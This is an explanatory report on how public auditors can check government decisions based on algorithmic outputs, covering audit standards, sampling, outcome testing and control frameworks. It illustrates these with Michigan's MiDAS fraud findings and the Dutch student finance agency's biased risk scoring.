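# How Auditors Can Check Government Decisions Based on Opaque Algorithms

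## What public auditors check, and why algorithmic outputs are hard to check

Public auditing is the independent examination of how government bodies use their money and powers. In most countries, this is the job of a supreme audit institution, such as the Netherlands Court of Audit or the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). These offices are external to the bodies they examine and report to the legislature, as Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing*. In Spain, France and Morocco, the office also has judicial powers and can recover misused public funds. Internal auditors, inspectorates, ombudsmen, and senior officials who answer for a department share the duty of checking. The word "supervisor" covers all of them.

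Public auditors are used to checking decisions that a person made and wrote down. Increasingly, the file instead contains an algorithm's output, which is a score, flag, category, recommendation or passage of text that a computer produced by following a set of instructions. An official may stop a benefit because a program flagged the claimant, or cancel a grant because a program put it in the wrong category. When the auditor asks why the program produced that output, quite possibly nobody at the agency knows.

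### Lawful, and worth the money

INTOSAI, the international organisation of supreme audit institutions, sets the common standards for public auditing. Its *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) divides audits into three types. Financial audits check whether accounts are accurate and matter less here. The other two types correspond to the two questions a supervisor asks about a government action.

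In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the body followed the rules that bind it, including laws, regulations, budget resolutions, its own policies and the terms it agreed to. To check that a single decision was legal, the auditor asks whether the body had a legal basis for it, followed the required procedure and decided on grounds that the law permits. An officer who has the power to cancel a grant and gives proper notice still breaks the law by cancelling it because of the applicant's religion.

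In a performance audit, the auditor asks whether the body spent with economy, efficiency and effectiveness, or more simply, whether the public got value for money. Economy concerns the price of inputs. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the European Union's spending, names three ways to fail at it: waste (buying what nobody needs), overpaying, and gold-plating (paying for better quality than the purpose requires). Efficiency concerns how much the body gets out of its resources, and effectiveness whether it achieves its aims. A ministry can comply with procurement law and still fail a performance audit, for example by buying laptops that nobody can use.

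### What counts as evidence

Audit evidence is any information an auditor uses to determine whether the matter under examination meets the criteria. For example, an auditor might examine a €40,000 grant for a new roof on a village hall. She can inspect documents, such as the application, the award letter and the roofer's invoice. She can interview the officer who approved the award, observe the office as it handles the next application, and write to the roofing firm to confirm that the money arrived. She can recalculate the amount from the published formula, or repeat the officer's whole assessment to see if she gets the same result. She can compare figures, such as the amounts awarded to this hall and to similar ones. She can also test the office's controls, which are the rules, approvals, tests and records that keep its process correct. One such test is to check that every award above €25,000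 has a second signature.

INTOSAI's *Compliance Audit Standard* (2019) describes weaknesses in all of these methods. Documents may be forged. People may behave differently when an auditor is watching, and observation covers only the moment it takes place. Interviews and questionnaires are usually not enough on their own, and a comparison of figures can never be the only technique. Auditors therefore combine methods, and they cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of it. INTOSAI lists recalculation, which checks the arithmetic, separately from re-performance, which repeats the audited body's own procedure. In both cases the auditor works out a result afresh and compares it with the recorded one, so this report calls both "re-performance".

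The evidence must be sufficient, meaning there is enough to persuade a knowledgeable person that the finding is reasonable. It must also be appropriate, meaning relevant, valid and reliable. INTOSAI links reliability to gathering the evidence by "a transparent and reproducible method". Under the same standard, criteria are reliable only if another auditor, using them in the same way in the same circumstances, would reach consistent conclusions. The working papers must let an experienced auditor with no earlier connection to the case understand what the first auditor did and why.

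Auditors insist on evidence for practical reasons. The audited body will often contest a finding, and in countries where the audit office is a court, an official may have to answer personally for a loss, which nobody should have to do on the basis of one auditor's impression. The evidence does not have to make a finding certain, since INTOSAI accepts that no audit can give absolute assurance. An auditor who cannot obtain the evidence can qualify her opinion if the gap is material but confined to certain items, or disclaim an opinion if the gap is material and pervasive.

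When the grant office uses an algorithm, some of the auditor's methods yield almost nothing. The file contains a number, the officer says the system returned it, and an observer sees someone reading a screen. The auditor can't recalculate the number without the formula. Confirmation from the roofer and comparison with other halls still work because neither depends on the program. Which methods work depends a good deal on the kind of system.

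### Rules, scores and language models

Some programs apply fixed rules that people wrote down. A housing office might pay each tenant the rent minus 30 per cent of household income, up to a ceiling. Anyone can recalculate a payment, and a lawyer can compare the rule with the statute. The UK's National Audit Office counts the model that set A-level exam grades in 2020 among these traditional algorithms. Its auditors are used to them because their basis is usually transparent. A transparent rule can still be a bad one, however, and the government abandoned those grades within days of publishing them, after a public outcry.

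A statistical score instead comes from a rule that software learns from past cases. Suppose the housing office gives its software 10,000 old claims, each with the investigators' verdict. The software finds the combination of features (changes of address, missing papers, length of the claim) that best separates the irregular claims from the sound ones. It then gives a new claim a score of 0.83, which estimates the chance that something is wrong with it. No official wrote this rule and no statute contains it, so the lawyer has no legal text to compare it with. The National Audit Office adds that outsiders cannot always tell in advance what rules such a model will learn, and that much of the progress in the field has come from models whose rules people find hard to understand.

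A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a prompt with likely words. Suppose a grants officer pastes in a project description, asks whether the project fits the minister's new priorities, and gets back "No" with two sentences of reasons. An auditor can read the question, but there is no rule to read that connects it to the answer. The same question may also get a different answer tomorrow, because the software often picks its words partly at random. And because the two sentences look just like the reasons in an ordinary file, this is the easiest kind of algorithmic output to mistake for evidence.

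For a January 2021 report, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked ministries and agencies for the algorithms they used in decisions about citizens and businesses. It received dozens. In *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues describe most of them as relatively simple, such as those that automated mass mailings or did a first sorting of benefit applications. The auditors found no fully self-learning algorithm that carried out policy without human intervention. These findings are now dated. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the US tax agency alone in June 2025. The foreword to EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), for which twelve European audit offices compared their governments' preparations, describes a move from pilots to full-scale use and predicts that the technology will become "increasingly language-driven".

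### Why a supervisor cannot follow the output

A system is opaque when the supervisor cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, traces opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms. Officials tend to say "black box" in all three cases, which is unfortunate because a remedy for one does little for the others.

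Some systems are hard to check because a vendor guards its trade secrets or an agency fears that fraudsters will learn what triggers a check. A statutory right of inspection or a contract clause can give auditors access, in confidence if necessary. GAO counted all 126 of the tax agency's uses, including 65 that were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it as research. Sometimes the agency itself relies on the vendor's word. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that a ministry had not addressed gaps in the vendor's own test reports on a system that checks citizens' identity by facial recognition.

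Audit offices whose staff lack training can teach them, hire specialists or bring in outside experts. INTOSAI allows the use of outside experts, though the office keeps sole responsibility for its report. All twelve countries in the EUROSAI audit reported a shortage of experts. People who worked on the same guidance disagree about how much expertise auditors need. Beckstrom, in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, an article introducing a white paper by five European audit offices, asks whether auditors need highly specialised technical knowledge and answers "Not necessarily", so long as the audited agency has ample documentation and staff who understand the model. The National Audit Office, which helped to write the white paper, wants auditors to understand common coding languages and have a basic grasp of cloud services. The Dutch auditors also had to hold meetings to agree on terms,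 because lawyers, managers, IT staff and data scientists meant different things by "bias", "black box" and "algorithm".

Even a skilled engineer with access to all of a system's code and a network's millions of numerical weights may be unable to explain why one claim scored 0.83 and another 0.41, because the model is too complex. The remaining options are to test the system's behaviour over many cases, insist on a simpler model, or keep the system out of decisions that require a stated reason.

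The sources of opacity can overlap, and all three are present when an untrained inspector has to check a vendor's secret neural network. But if most systems elsewhere resemble those the Dutch auditors found in 2021, auditors could understand a fair number of supposed black boxes by firmly requesting the records and having one competent person read them. The supervisor has to know that the system exists, though. According to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, a report on a 2026 audit in New South Wales, all ten agencies the auditors examined kept an AI register, but only four recorded in it the AI they had formally assessed.

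### Three questions about one output

Suppose the housing office suspends payment on every claim that scores above 0.8, and a supervisor reviews the claim that scored 0.83. To check whether the score was computed as intended, she could run the claim through the same version of the model with the same data and see whether she gets 0.83 again.

Recomputing the score exactly does not show whether the law allowed the office to base the suspension on it. The law may allow suspension only on established facts about the claimant, and an estimate drawn from other people's claims is not such a fact. The score may also depend on nationality, which the law may forbid the office to consider.

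Auditors also check whether acting on the score made sense. Suppose 1,000 claims passed the threshold, each investigation cost €300, and the investigators found 100 irregular claims and recovered €1,500 on each. The office would have spent €300,000 to recover €150,000, and left 900 legitimate claimants without their allowance during the investigations. Unless the checks deter a lot of fraud, that is poor value, even if the office had lawful grounds to act and the score was computed correctly.

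Correct computation, legality and value for money are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. A miscalculated score may even lead to a suspension that the office could have justified on other evidence. Auditors exist to answer the questions of legality and value for money, and checking the computation is a step towards both. Technical people find the computation the most natural part to check, so there is a constant temptation to treat a correct computation as proof of the other two.

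### Around the computer or through it

Auditors have had to check systems they could not read before. When companies moved their payrolls onto computers, auditors disagreed about whether to examine the program at all. Auditing "around" the computer meant checking its inputs and outputs. For example, an auditor might calculate fifty employees' pay by hand from their time cards and compare the results with their cheques. Auditing "through" the computer meant testing the program itself, for example by entering invented transactions, including some with deliberate errors, to see whether it rejected the incorrect ones.

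Davis (1968), in *Auditing & EDP*, a handbook for American accountants on electronic data processing, described the program in the first approach as a black box, whose workings the auditor infers from known inputs and outputs. He thought the method economical and satisfactory when processing was simple, printouts were detailed and each total could be traced back to its source documents. He disliked the phrase "around the computer" because it suggested that the auditor could ignore the machine and its controls. His main warning, which still holds, was that the method misses any program error that does not show up in the outputs the auditor samples, and does not reveal missing controls.

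In June 1983 GAO (1983), then the General Accounting Office, wrote in the introduction to a bibliography for its auditors that auditing around the computer was "no longer a viable approach in many cases", citing online databases and audit trails that nobody could see. *Fifty years of IT auditing* (2023), a history in the Dutch professional journal Compact, describes how auditors moved in the 1990s from checking large samples of data towards checking systems and their controls, then moved partly back as data analysis became easier. It also gives a reason to keep some of each kind of check, which is that tests on the data in a file can do little to show that the file is complete.

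Both approaches work less well on machine-learning systems. Davis's inference works because a payroll program treats every hourly worker alike, so fifty correct cheques are good evidence that the fifty-first is correct. A complex model can give two similar claims very different scores, so an auditor can use a sample to estimate how often the model errs but can infer much less about any one claim outside it. A language model may even give a different result when it is run again on a claim in the sample. Auditing through the computer is also difficult, because a neural network contains numerical weights rather than rules an auditor can read.

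There are four competing views on what supervisors should do. The first is that they should check a set of the system's decisions against the law and the facts, without examining the system itself. The second is that the agency should have to prove, through its rules, approvals, tests and records, that it had the system under control. The third is that the auditor should obtain the code and data, recompute the output and compare it with what the agency recorded. The fourth and strictest is that a public body should act on an output only when an official can state the reasons for the decision, and should do without the system when nobody can.

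## First view: test the decisions and leave the system closed

When a housing office stops a tenant's allowance, the statute governs that decision, the tenant can appeal against it, and it costs or saves public money. People who hold the first view therefore think the supervisor should examine decisions and can leave the software alone. She works out what each decision in a set should have been and counts how many the office got wrong. Auditors have always checked officials this way, since nobody can observe a caseworker's reasoning directly either. The Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability*, an essay from an American think tank, quotes an investor who makes the same comparison. The essay describes explanations as somewhat useful for simple algorithms, but suggests measures such as error analysis for important decisions by complex ones.

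The approach is also practical. It works the same way on a fixed rule, a statistical score and a language model, and a vendor's trade secrets don't prevent it. The tester must know housing law, but auditors of housing offices already do. She may not need the agency's cooperation. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, mention "adversarial" audits, in which an independent outsider assesses what a system does and whom it affects without working with its developers.

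### Why not just ask for the code?

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, argues that disclosing a program's source code, the text its programmers wrote, is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. This is the best-known argument against relying on source code, which is the first thing many people demand.

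Disclosing the code is not enough, because experts who read code miss things. The Heartbleed flaw put most internet users at risk and sat for two years in software whose code anyone could read. With machine learning, the code shows how the software learns but not the rule it learned from the data. A reader also can't tell from the code alone whether the office used that program, or that version of it, on the tenant's claim. If the program draws random numbers, a second run may give another result, and an official could quietly rerun it until he got the one he wanted. Disclosure can also tip off fraudsters and expose private data. Another article, *Seeing without knowing*, lists ten limits of transparency as a way to hold such systems to account.

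Kroll and colleagues only partly support the first view, though. They say that disclosure is unnecessary because engineers can build a system to prove that it applied the same rule to everyone, even while its code stays secret. They don't claim that testing its decisions is enough. They call black-box evaluation the "least powerful" of the available methods, because a tester can try only a small part of the possible inputs and learns little about why two of them led to different outputs. Kroll (2018) later argued in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable.

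Kim (2017) gives this view better support in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to the 2017 article. Kim argues that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code, so good design can't guarantee an unbiased system. If that is right, someone has to check the outcomes however well the engineers did their work.

### Four tests

The simplest test is to decide a random sample of cases again by hand. The auditor uses random numbers to draw the sample from a complete list of the office's decisions, preferably taken from its payment records, because a list from the system itself may omit cases that the system dropped. A colleague then removes the score, the flag and the officer's conclusion from each file, since a reviewer who knows that the program suspected a tenant will tend to find grounds for suspicion. Working separately, two reviewers who know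 the law decide each case from the remaining evidence. They settle their differences before they look at what the office decided. They then sort the mismatches into mistakes of law, fact and amount, because a wrong suspension is more serious than a payment that is €2 short.

The auditor can also test the system with invented cases whose answers she knows. If the law cuts off the allowance at a certain income, she writes one claim a euro below the limit and another a euro above it. She adds a claim from a tenant with no income and one from someone who moved house mid-month. She writes down the correct answers beforehand and ideally gets the agency's lawyers to agree to them, to avoid disputes later. Agency staff then enter the claims into a copy of the live system while she watches. Auditors tested early payroll programs in much the same way. The test suits rules that come from a statute better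 than it suits statistical scores, because no law specifies whether an invented tenant should score 0.83 or 0.41.

An auditor can test those systems by changing one fact and comparing the results. She copies a real claim, alters only the tenant's nationality, and runs both versions. If the score changes, the office has relied on something that the law may forbid it to consider. She can also double a tenant's income, which ought to matter, and see whether the output changes. She doesn't need to know the right answer in either case, only whether the two answers should differ. Because a language model's answers vary, she has to run each version perhaps fifty times and compare how often each is refused. Kroll and colleagues cite an earlier use of this method, a 1991 study in which American car dealers offered women and minorities worse prices than they offered white men who bargained in the same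 way.

Nationality tends to go with neighbourhood, type of school and surname. If the auditor changes the nationality but not the postcode, a program that uses postcode as a stand-in for nationality will still pass this test.

Comparing error rates between groups can catch such stand-ins. For each group, the auditor works out what share of the tenants entitled to their allowance the office wrongly suspended. If it suspended 2 per cent of the entitled tenants born in the country and 6 per cent of those born abroad, those born abroad were three times as likely to be wrongly suspended, whatever facts the program used. She can do the same for ineligible tenants whom the office kept paying. Knowing who belongs to which group is difficult, since European privacy law restricts records of ethnicity and religion. A national statistics office can sometimes link the records in a secure setting and return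 only totals.

### How many cases to check

Suppose the housing office gets 5 per cent of its decisions wrong. One random case is then correct with probability 0.95, two are both correct with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and 59 are all correct with probability 0.95^59, which is 0.0485. So if the auditor checks 59 random cases and finds no error, either the error rate is below 5 per cent or she has drawn a sample that had less than a 1 in 20 chance of being error-free. Auditors express this as "below 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence". To support "below 1 per cent" she needs 299 clean cases, because 0.99^299 is 0.0495. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate.

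The sample size the auditor needs hardly depends on the size of the caseload, so a sample of 59 works about as well for ten million decisions as for ten thousand. If one of the 59 cases is wrong, however, she can conclude only that the error rate is below about 8 per cent. To conclude that it is below 5 per cent, she would need a sample of 93 with no more than that one error. She should fix the sample size in advance, or she will be tempted to stop whenever the figures look good.

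Random samples are poor at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has about a 74 per cent chance of missing it (0.999^300). An auditor would need 2,995 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, which is more than most audit offices can re-decide by hand.

Fortunately, software errors tend to cluster, unlike a tired official's slips, because a program that misreads one kind of document will misread it repeatedly. Suppose the office made 100,000 decisions, of which 500 concerned tenants with income from abroad, and the program got 100 of those 500 wrong. That is one error in 1,000 over the whole caseload, and a random sample of 300 would contain on average 1.5 of these tenants. But if the auditor draws 14 cases at random from the 500, she has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one error. She has to guess where to look,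 and good places to start are exceptions in the statute, recent changes to the rules, and the subjects of complaints and appeals.

For the same reason, she should sample flagged and unflagged cases separately. If the system flagged 2,000 of the 100,000, a simple random sample of 300 would include only about six of them, although those are the people the office may have wrongly accused. A hundred flagged cases would show how often the accusations were false, and a hundred unflagged ones would show how often the system missed cases it should have flagged. To calculate the overall error rate, she must weight each group's rate by its share of the caseload. With 10 errors among the flagged hundred and 1 among the unflagged hundred, the overall rate is about 1.2 per cent. Combining the two samples without weighting them would give 5.5 per cent.

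### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan decided tens of thousands of cases again by hand, but only after the harm was done. Starting in October 2013, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide that people had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The people accused faced penalties, deductions from their wages and the loss of tax refunds. The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

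Agency staff then checked the files to see whether each claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether the claimant had tried to commit fraud. They had reviewed 22,427 cases by the time the Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93 per cent. A court-approved agreement that month stopped the state from collecting money on any of these findings until staff had reviewed the case individually.

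The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the full results for 62,784 cases in which the person had paid or owed a penalty and had not appealed. Staff reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that it had started and passed to an investigator. The state began refunding $20.8 million. The Associated Press reported that the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before.

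In most of the reversed cases, the program had correctly identified an overpayment but classified it as fraud even though the person had not meant to defraud anyone. An auditor who had checked only the amounts would have passed many of these cases.

The review was not a proper blind test. The agency was checking its own work, and staff could see the findings they were confirming or reversing. After a lawsuit and bad press, they may also have favoured the claimants. The gap between 85 and 44 per cent doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the two sets of cases may have differed from the start. Staff reviewed only fraud findings, so the review doesn't show how much fraud MiDAS missed.

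Even so, if 85 per cent of the computer's findings were wrong from the beginning, an auditor who re-decided just two at random would have found at least one wrong finding about 98 times in 100. If the staff were far too generous and the true rate was half that, re-deciding six cases would still have turned up an error 96 times in 100. Someone with a free afternoon and some knowledge of unemployment law could have stopped this in the first month without seeing the code.

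### Whom the Dutch student finance agency checked

The Dutch case was harder, because a review of individual files would not have revealed the problem. The Executive Agency for Education (DUO) pays student grants in the Netherlands, and until 2023 it checked whether students who received the grant for living away from home lived at the address they gave. A simple rule-based program gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. Officials then worked down each region's list in order of score and picked by hand whom to check.

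In 2023 journalists reported that, of 376 students whom lawyers had defended against accusations by DUO, 367 had a migration background. DUO hired a foundation, Algorithm Audit, to investigate. According to its report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing bias"), the three criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court rulings. Yet the investigators found no sign that parliament, the ministry, the government's internal auditors, journalists or lawyers had ever warned DUO that the criteria might be biased. DUO checked for direct discrimination in 2019 and correctly found none, because the program didn't use nationality or origin. For the same reason, an auditor who changed a student's nationality and reran the case would have gotten the same result.

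A comparison between groups settled the matter. DUO held no data on students' origins, so Statistics Netherlands supplied totals for groups of more than ten people, rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to follow the 248,650 students who held the grant in February 2014 through each step of the process. Students with a non-European migration background made up 22 per cent of the grant holders, 36 per cent of those whom the program rated high risk, and 63.2 per cent of the 2,810 whom officials selected for a check. Compared with students of Dutch origin, they were 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk rating, 6.2 times as likely to be selected, and 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found no misuse.

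Most of the inequality therefore arose after the program had finished, and an auditor who examined only the program, by any method, would have missed it. Among students whom the program had rated high risk, officials were still 5.5 times as likely to select one with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials. It pointed to work instructions that, for example, excluded student houses from visits and treated registration with relatives as a reason to visit. In 2019 the program rated students with a non-European background high risk slightly less often than students of Dutch origin, partly because it put many of them in an "unknown" category when it had no address for their parents. Officials still selected them 3.6 times as often.

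Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that the education minister had written to parliament that the bias looked even more pronounced than he had thought. The government apologised and set aside €61 million in compensation. Unequal selection can be legal, because European law allows a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. But the Dutch data protection authority decided that DUO had no objective justification for its risk factors and had broken European privacy law, according to DataGuidance, which reports on privacy regulation.

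Where no statistics office can help, auditors can use software to search for groups that a system treats differently. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, did this with the same 2014 records, without using any data on origin. Their software repeatedly split the students into clusters to separate clusters with many high-risk ratings from clusters with few, and they held back a fifth of the records to check that the differences were real. This produced three clusters, in which the program had rated 3, 19 and 50 per cent of students high risk. They then used the national statistics to estimate that 10, 17 and 41 per cent of the students in these clusters had a non-European background.

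The result is less impressive than it looks because the software sorted students by the same three facts the program had used to score them, so the cluster with the most high-risk ratings was bound to resemble the program's own rule. The link with origin came from the statistics. Holstege and colleagues recommend the tool only as a starting point for human experts, which seems right.

### Objections

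The most obvious objection is that nobody may know the right answer. Officials disagree, and in the year to September 2016 administrative law judges in Michigan reversed or modified 41 per cent of the unemployment agency's decisions, though often on facts that the agency had not seen. If two competent reviewers disagree on one file in ten, even a flawless system will look wrong in some cases when tested against either of them. The auditor can reduce this problem by counting as errors only the decisions that both reviewers, working separately, call wrong, and by publishing how often they disagreed. Where the law leaves a wide choice, she can instead change one fact in a file and compare the decisions, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

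Predictions are harder to check. A score of 0.83 is not necessarily wrong when the tenant turns out to be honest, because it implies a 17 percent chance of that. The auditor can only check whether about 83 of every 100 tenants with that score had irregular claims, which requires knowing how their cases ended.

The auditor often doesn't know which decisions were right, because an agency learns the truth only about the people it investigates. Of the 298,882 students in the data of Holstege and colleagues, DUO had established an outcome for 3,179, or about 1 per cent. They therefore compared how often the program rated each group high risk, not how often it was right. Algorithm Audit describes a magnifying-glass effect, in which DUO checked students with a non-European background more and so found more misuse among them, which can easily look like a reason to check them more.

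Random checks solve this problem, and DUO had made some. It visited 387 randomly chosen students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and found that 3.6 and 3.8 per cent respectively were wrongly receiving the grant. Its targeted checks had found misuse in 38.9 per cent of cases in 2014 and 35.3 per cent in 2019. A targeted visit was therefore about ten times as likely as a random one to uncover misuse, but the targeting was still discriminatory.

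The random samples also let Algorithm Audit test the criteria themselves. Distance from the parents had some connection with misuse, but the evidence for age and type of education was too weak to establish one. The samples were too small to show whether misuse differed by origin. About 85 of the 387 students would have had a non-European background, and a misuse rate of 3.6 per cent would mean about three cases among them. To have a good chance of noticing even a doubled rate in one group, DUO would have needed between 2,000 and 3,000 random visits, roughly as many as all the checks for which it selected students in 2014. An agency that wants to know whether its suspicions are fair has to spend a substantial part of its budget on checking people it doesn't suspect. Few agencies will do this voluntarily, so auditors should probably insist on it.

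The remaining objection is that outcome tests can reveal a fault but not its cause. Kroll and colleagues correctly point out that a program may treat two similar cases differently because someone wrote a special rule, because the cases fall on either side of a sensible line, or because the program overreacts to small changes. Defenders of the first view reply that the auditor only has to establish that the decisions were wrong, and the agency can find out why. Michigan stopped the automatic findings and began its refunds while an outside expert was still finishing a review of MiDAS. The DUO figures also show that measuring every step can narrow down where a fault lies, even if the measurements don't explain it.

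That reply works well when the test finds something. When it finds nothing, not knowing the causes matters more, because the auditor can't tell which untested cases resemble the ones she tried. She can try every combination of inputs in a small system, and DUO's three criteria allowed only 180. A system that takes in twenty yes-or-no facts has more than a million. A clean result also applies only to the version she tested, and the agency may install a new one the following week. She has to look at the agency's records of its changes to know whether it did.

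## Second view: make the agency prove its controls

A clean outcome test covers only one version of a system, so supporters of the second view examine how the agency runs it. The housing office chose its program, paid for it, switched it on and now stops people's allowances because of it. So it should be able to show that someone tested the program before it went live, that a named official approved it, that staff keep watching the results, and that the law allows this use. The supervisor asks for the evidence and checks it.

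Audit offices favour this approach partly because it leaves responsibility with the public body. Many government algorithms come from outside suppliers, who may want to keep secret how they work. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) says that the government can't just rely on what a supplier tells it, and that algorithms it buys must meet the same requirements as those it builds.

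This approach also lets an auditor treat missing evidence as a finding. Normally, she might have to qualify her opinion if she couldn't get evidence. Here, if the housing office can't produce a test report, she can report that the office doesn't know whether its program is any good, without having to work that out herself.

That finding is more serious if a rule required the document. European privacy law requires a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people concerned, before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to put them at high risk. If the office needed an assessment and never wrote one, it broke the law. If no rule required a test report, its absence shows only weak control by the office. Neither missing document proves that a particular tenant lost her allowance unlawfully.

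### What the auditor asks for

The best-known guide to this work is the white paper that Beckstrom introduced. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published it in November 2020 and updated it in 2023. The five offices drew on their audits of ordinary software projects, some pilot audits of machine learning, and scientific findings, according to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement by Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof. Beckstrom and the other auditors wrote the guide for colleagues with some knowledge of quantitative methods. It comes with a spreadsheet that auditors can use to build their own questionnaires.

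Many of the questions would suit any government project, such as whether the agency had a clear goal and, if consultants built the model, who will maintain it after they leave. Others are specific to machine learning but still easy to ask. Suppose the housing office's software learned from 10,000 old claims and the developers then measured its accuracy on the same claims. The measured accuracy will probably be too high, because the software can fit quirks of those claims that won't recur in new ones. The auditor can discover the overlap by asking which claims the developers used for training and which for testing.

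The UK National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* describes how AI projects tend to go wrong. Developers work to improve a single metric and neglect compliance and fairness. The officials who will use the model never tell the developers what they need, and end up with a model that slows routine work.

The Netherlands Court of Audit published its own list of about sixty questions in January 2021. The list covers simple rules as well as machine learning, and gives the risk that each question addresses. The auditor starts with seven general questions, such as whether the algorithm uses personal data and whether it advises an official or acts alone. The answers determine which of the other questions she needs. She examines the algorithm from five perspectives.

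The first is governance and accountability, or who does what. For the housing office, she would want the memo stating the score's purpose, the name of the official responsible for the score, regular written assessments of its risks, and the contract with the supplier.

The second, model and data, has the most questions. She asks whether the data represent the people to whom the office applies the algorithm, and whether anyone has updated the algorithm since the law changed. If parliament raised the ceiling on the allowance in January and the program still uses last year's figure, she can find the error just by comparing the statute with the program's settings. She also asks whether the data include information that staff record only after they know the outcome. Suppose the old claims include a field for "recovery letter sent". Staff fill it in only after finding an irregularity, so a model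 that uses it will look accurate in testing but fail on new claims. She can catch this without knowing any statistics by asking when staff fill in each field.

Under privacy, the auditor checks the legal basis for using personal data, whether the office uses more of it than it needs, and whether the people concerned can find out how the algorithm affects them. The fourth perspective, IT general controls, covers the ordinary precautions of any computer department, such as access rights, passwords, logs and back-ups. If anyone in the office can lower the program's threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, a thorough test in March doesn't show how the program will work in April. The auditor therefore checks who changed the code, when, and who approved the change.

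The fifth perspective is ethics. The Dutch auditors marked questions under the other four with the ethical principle each one serves, such as fairness or respect for human autonomy, instead of writing separate ethics questions.

Perhaps ten of the sixty questions, such as whether the developers had good grounds for the settings they chose before training, need someone who understands modelling. A generalist can answer the rest and bring in a specialist for those ten. The National Audit Office's wish for auditors who know common coding languages makes most sense for the specialist questions.

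GAO published a framework in June 2021 with four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Audit offices have since produced longer and more practical lists. The British National Audit Office made its *AI auditing tool* with the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. The tool has separate sections on evaluation before launch, changes to the system and monitoring in live use. In its *Guide artificial intelligence audit* (2026), the Swiss Federal Audit Office also says that investments in AI should bring demonstrable benefits within a reasonable time.

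Public bodies can ask themselves such questions. According to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*, the National Audit Office advises their audit committees to ask whether the organisation is clear about why it is using AI, and warns them not to assume that productivity gains will become savings across the organisation.

For an audit in 2023–24, Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, merged the white paper's questions with the Dutch ones into its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*. The auditors rate each answer low, medium or high, count these as 0, 0.5 and 1, and calculate a percentage for each principle. The percentage is convenient but can hide a fatal gap. For example, one of the twelve privacy questions is whether the agency has documented its legal basis for using the data. A system rated low on that question and high on the other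 eleven scores 92 per cent. The auditors rate every question separately, so anyone who reads the individual ratings can find the gap.

### What Dutch auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit first tried its questions on three algorithms. One recommended extra checks on citizens' applications, one spotted unusual objects for inspectors, and one used facial recognition to let people into a building or site. Two of the three owners couldn't prove that they controlled the risks. Both had handed over management of the algorithm, one to a company and the other to a shared government service. Their officials assumed that the provider had proper IT controls, but when the auditors asked for evidence, they couldn't supply it, or couldn't supply it quickly. The ministry that ran its own algorithm had documents for every perspective.

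The auditors also found that privacy experts, programmers and data specialists had often helped to develop the algorithms. But the ministries tended to leave out lawyers and policy advisers, who would have known whether the result was legal and served its purpose.

The full audit followed in May 2022. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three of the nine met all the basic requirements. One matched traffic fines to number plates, one checked the regularity of benefit payments, and one decided whether people were medically fit to drive. The last shows that an algorithm with serious consequences can pass.

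The six failures had different causes. The police had not checked for bias in a system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely. The National Office for Identity Data couldn't verify for itself that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. That office and the migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the supplier on who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

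The auditors deliberately chose algorithms with large effects and high risks, so three passes out of nine is weak evidence about Dutch algorithms in general. The housing benefit program was one of those with faulty IT controls. The auditors showed that the department running it was exposed to unauthorised access, which could corrupt the data those payments depend on, but they did not show that the program had paid anyone the wrong amount.

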